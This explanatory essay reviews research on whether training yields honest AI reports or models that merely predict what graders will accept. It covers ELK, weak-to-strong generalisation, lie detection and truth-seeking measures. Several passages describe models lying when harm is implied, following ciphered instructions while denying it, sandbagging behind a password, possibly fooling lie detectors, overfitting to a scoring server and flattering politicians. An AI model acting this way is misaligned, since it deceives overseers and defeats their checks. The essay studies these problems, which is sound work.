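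Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent share concepts, so both mean the same thing by "correct". The simulator can therefore arise even when the agent's concepts don't need to be translated into the developers'. If their concepts differ, it may be unclear what an honest answer would be. An argument that honesty is easy to learn when concepts match might also fail for a system with very different ones.

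### What could make training favour honesty

Learning algorithms tend to favour some rules over others that fit the data equally well. If they favour simpler rules, training might produce honest reporting, because a model that has found a timing fault only has to report it, while a model simulating the engineer also has to work out whether the engineer would notice. Suppose a rule's chance of emerging halves with each extra bit needed to describe it. If simulation takes 120 bits, honest reporting is about a million times more likely than simulation if it takes 100 bits, and about a million times less likely if it takes 140.

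Christiano and colleagues worry about a case of this second sort. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that a system might represent the world atom by atom, which would make reporting where the diamond is more complicated than simulating a person. They admit that this example is not very realistic, but expect less extreme mismatches with human concepts to cause similar trouble. The concern is more immediate for language models, because their original training rewarded them for predicting what people write, so they may already have much of what they need to simulate a person.

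The trainer can also try to reward behaviour that a simulator would not show. One proposal reviewed in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* was to reward answers that vary with the system's internal state. A direct translator answers differently when someone has tampered with the camera, while a human simulator answers "yes, the diamond is there" either way. But a simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary without revealing what had happened.

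Another approach is to use evidence from inside the model, since the problem arises when training depends only on the model's behaviour. If a trainer could read the model's belief about a program, she could reward the model for reporting it. However, the probes tested so far often find something other than truth. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, also found that probing for truth and steering activations towards honesty worked less well than simple prompting and fine-tuning. They add that training a model against a lie detector might not be safe unless the detector is robust, presumably because the model could learn to fool it.

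A trainer can also let the evaluator observe more. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Similarly, a specialist could plant timing faults in some programs and label those programs correctly, which would penalise a model for predicting the engineer's judgement. But the model might then learn to predict the specialist's judgement. Christiano and colleagues raised this objection to a similar proposal in which a skilled operator stages thefts that fool everyone else.

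Evaluators may improve as models do. *UQ* (2025), a study of how to assess answers to unsolved questions, tested increasingly capable OpenAI models on 500 difficult exam questions. The models' accuracy in judging proposed answers rose faster than their accuracy in answering. Their ability to judge answers also carried over to another set of questions without changes to the prompts. An evaluator that improved in this way would err on fewer questions, but *UQ* could measure the improvement only where the answers were known.

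### Whether the theorems apply to Scientist AI

Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to non-agentic systems like Scientist AI, citing the 2025 paper that introduced it, but they don't work through the case. Their theorems don't apply directly, because they concern a model that earns reward when its answer matches an evaluator's verdict. Scientist AI would instead learn by explaining records of what people said, and nobody would grade its answers to factual questions.

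The problem could recur in the claims that the relabelling process marks as facts. If the process makes predictable mistakes, the model can fit those claims best by learning what the process accepts, much as in Theorem 5.1. If the process makes no mistakes, the model could still learn to treat the factual form as meaning either "this is true" or "this is what the process would accept", much as in Theorem 5.2.

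Bengio and colleagues assume that the model will understand factual questions as people intend. In Friedl and colleagues' terms, this means that training favors the intended interpretation over the other. The theorems show why this assumption needs testing, though they don't refute it.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Experiments are needed to find out how often training produces a simulator. Those on easy-to-hard generalisation train a model on easier questions and test it on harder ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted questions from six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels and tested models of several families and sizes. The larger the gap between the training and test levels, the less the training carried over, whether the test questions were harder or easier.

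*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that Qwen models trained on easier cases of a task, such as plans with three steps, also did better on harder ones, such as plans with five. Every training method except plain imitation of examples produced this gain. But the gain was almost zero or negative when the same procedure appeared in a different representation, for instance outside computer code. Philosophical questions may differ from checkable questions even more than these representations differed from each other.

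These experiments test whether ability carries over, but they can't detect an evaluation simulator. Both the easy and the hard questions were graded against the answer key, so a model that had learned to predict the key would have scored as well as one that had learned to be right.

### Students that outperform their teachers

A better test has a grader who makes mistakes and a tester who knows the answers. Burns and other researchers set one up in 2023, in work on weak-to-strong generalisation. A less capable model, the teacher, takes the place of the human grader and labels questions for a more capable model, the student. The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered,

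PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy),

where the ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap. An evaluation simulator that reproduced every label would recover none of it.

Students can outperform their teachers, so they don't always become simulators. But *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that they tend to do worse than models trained on correct labels. Wrong labels do much more harm when the test questions differ from the training questions, and confidently wrong labels can make learning fail completely.

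These successes don't contradict Theorem 5.1, because a student that has not fully learned its teacher's errors can still be right where the teacher is wrong. According to *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), researchers usually assume that the student already represents the task well and that the labels only need to bring out what it has already learned. One method therefore rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions. This makes the student less likely to adopt a label that contradicts its prediction, but it helps only if the prediction is usually right in those cases.

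*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes another method, which gives the student several teachers and starts with questions on which they all agree. The student then learns how much weight to give each teacher. It usually gave the most weight to the best one without being told which that was. Starting from agreement would not help with timing faults that all the teachers overlooked.

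Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports an experiment in which a model with 0.5 billion parameters taught a Qwen model with 4 billion to judge which chat responses people would prefer. Two human researchers spent seven days improving earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Copies of Claude then worked for another five days, or about 800 hours in total, and recovered 0.97.

But Claude could submit its attempts to a server that scored them using the correct labels, so its search relied on information that a trainer would not have for questions nobody can check. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results then disappeared in production. Anthropic considers the main bottleneck to be designing evaluations on which such agents can make progress without overfitting.

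### Training models to be honest

Weak-to-strong experiments measure accuracy, but Wang and colleagues measured honesty, using models that gave false answers despite evidence that they knew the answers were false. In one of their five settings, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt was neutral, but incorrectly when it implied that the user wanted to cause harm. In another, the researchers trained a model to follow instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny doing so. An overseer who couldn't read the cipher could not have checked the denial.

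The researchers did not train on labelled examples from these settings, because a trainer would not have them in the cases where honesty matters most. They trained the models on unrelated data, in which users encouraged deception and the model responded honestly. The average rate of honest answers rose from 27% to 52%, and prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. The training data did not contain the facts that the models had been lying about, so the models must already have had this knowledge.

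This is good evidence that honesty can carry over to situations without supervision, though about a third of the answers were still dishonest. We also sometimes can't tell what a model believes. In a third setting, the researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems poorly unless the prompt contained a password. When they had the model continue the conversation as a simulated user, it called 77% of its wrong solutions wrong, but it also called about 40% of its correct solutions wrong.

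Later work supports the finding that such training can carry over. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods reduced the targeted behaviour and also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used. In its account of the research, Anthropic describes sycophancy as a failure to hold to the truth, so this test again needed questions whose true answers someone knew.

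An honest model can still be wrong, as the papal LatGPT was about the planets. To answer open questions well, a model must also revise its beliefs, which honesty training does not directly teach.

### Whether truth-seeking is a single trait

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* examined whether training against one failure of truth-seeking also reduces others. The researchers identified seven failures and looked for a way to measure each. The work is part of *Operationalizing Truth-Seeking in AI*, a series of posts about why models that can do mathematics and programming still can't do good philosophy or theoretical alignment research.

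| Failure | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|
| Hiding conceptual confusion | Ratings by a judge model |
| Avoiding offence at the expense of accuracy | Ratings by a judge model |
| Parroting common wisdom | Ratings by a judge model |
| Confirmation bias | Whether starting beliefs predict how beliefs change |
| Sycophancy in reasoning | Whether a user's support for a wrong answer makes reasoning worse |
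| Inconsistent beliefs | How well a model's answers predict one another |
| Claims too vague to test | Whether an answer helps another model predict search results |

Six of the measures showed some promise. The vagueness test failed because different predictor models gave conflicting results about which answers helped, and the scores did not correlate with LMArena rankings.

When the researchers trained on one measure and tested on another, training was useless or harmful about half the time. Only two pairs of measures showed significant transfer. Training for consistency on conceptual questions reduced conceptual confusion, and training for accuracy on forecasts made forecasts more consistent. In both cases, the training and the test covered the same subject. No training in this comparison carried over to forecast accuracy.

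The researchers also compared system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Prompts that made models better at forecasting were no more likely than other prompts to make them better at judging academic papers.

Training directly on forecasts was more successful. Using the Brier score as the reward made a model better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Fine-tuning on examples improved forecasts less and made calibration worse. The Brier training also made the model less likely to sacrifice accuracy to avoid offence, so some of the benefit carried over.

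The clearest exception to the general pattern was training that rewarded a model for mentioning the same considerations as a human-written answer. The model improved greatly on other subjects and measures, and began giving numerical probabilities without being trained to. But the researchers thought it had mainly become better at listing considerations, with no obvious improvement in its judgment. Training it on forecasts afterwards worked poorly, even though forecasting requires weighing considerations, which the earlier training seems to have left out.

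The researchers describe the study as preliminary, and some of its comparisons used models from before mid-2024. The measures are also imperfect. For example, the judge model's ratings correlated at about 0.6 with human ratings. If two measures each correlated at 0.6 with the same underlying trait and their errors were unrelated, they would correlate with each other at only 0.36. Measurement error may therefore explain some of the missing transfer, though it would not explain why training sometimes made things worse.

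### Grading the reasoning instead of the answer

If people can't grade a model's conclusions, they might still be able to grade how it reached them. One proposal is to reward AI agents for taking effective steps to improve their beliefs. The graders would need to recognise good research, but their own beliefs would not have to be accurate. To limit bias, they would avoid subjects they have strong opinions about. For example, they could ask how a student loan policy will affect university enrolment, but not whether guns should be legal. They could also withhold all research published after 2020 and see how much of it the agents rediscover.

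The proposal assumes that the agents are not badly misaligned to begin with, meaning that they mostly do their work in earnest, as most people do. If this remains true as the work gets harder, relying on them would be no worse than relying on human researchers, who also have biases. The agents could help keep it true by correcting themselves. Defenders accept that an agent that wanted approval would not meet this assumption. It might learn a lot about the minimum wage and then tell politicians what they wanted to hear.

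Critics reply that this assumes too much of what the training is supposed to achieve. An agent trained to appear earnest will appear earnest whether or not it is, and an agent can be neither honest nor deliberately deceptive, for example if its goals change with its surroundings. They also doubt that graders can recognise good reasoning. Training might produce work that looks careful but contains subtle errors, and an expert could need longer to find them than to do the work herself. Defenders answer that training would also reward agents for finding subtle errors, but this covers only errors that people can eventually recognise.

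Rediscovering past research is also an imperfect test, because an agent might realise that people already know the answer and behave differently when they don't. Preventing this could mean withholding so much knowledge that the agent would no longer be useful. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that ordinary science depends on conceptual work, such as deciding whether an experiment measures what its designers think it does. Training on experimental results alone would therefore produce a good scientist only if it happened to improve conceptual work too.

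Grading the reasoning does not remove the original ambiguity, because a model could learn either to reason well or to reason in a way that graders find convincing. Grading the reasoning could still help if people judge methods better than conclusions. For example, a grader in 1543 might have seen the value of comparing a theory with new observations even if she believed the Earth stood still.

### Behaving accurately and valuing truth

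Suppose the software company tests its model on programs with planted timing faults, and the model finds faults that the engineer would have missed. The model is then not simply predicting her verdict, but it might be predicting a specialist's. Every such test needs someone who knows the answer, so it can't distinguish a model that values truth from one that tries to agree with the best-informed person who might check.

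An experimenter can learn more by changing the facts and the grader separately. She could leave the program alone and tell the model that a different person will grade the answer. Then she could keep the same grader and repair the fault in a way that this grader would not notice. If the model's answer depends only on what is correct, it should change when the program is repaired but stay the same when the grader changes. A model that predicts its grader's judgment should change its answer only when the grader changes. A model that always predicts the same expert's judgment would pass both tests if that expert could recognise the fault, but it would still give the expert's opinion on a question that no expert can answer.

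These tests mainly measure whether a model is disposed to keep answering accurately when conditions change, which is one of the three readings of "values accuracy". They provide less evidence about whether the model is accurate because it aims at truth. The limited transfer between kinds of truth-seeking is some evidence that the models tested do not have this aim, because a model that aimed at truth would have a reason to reduce both its confirmation bias and its vagueness. But broad transfer would not establish the aim, because a model that wanted a demanding evaluator's approval would also have a reason to reduce both.
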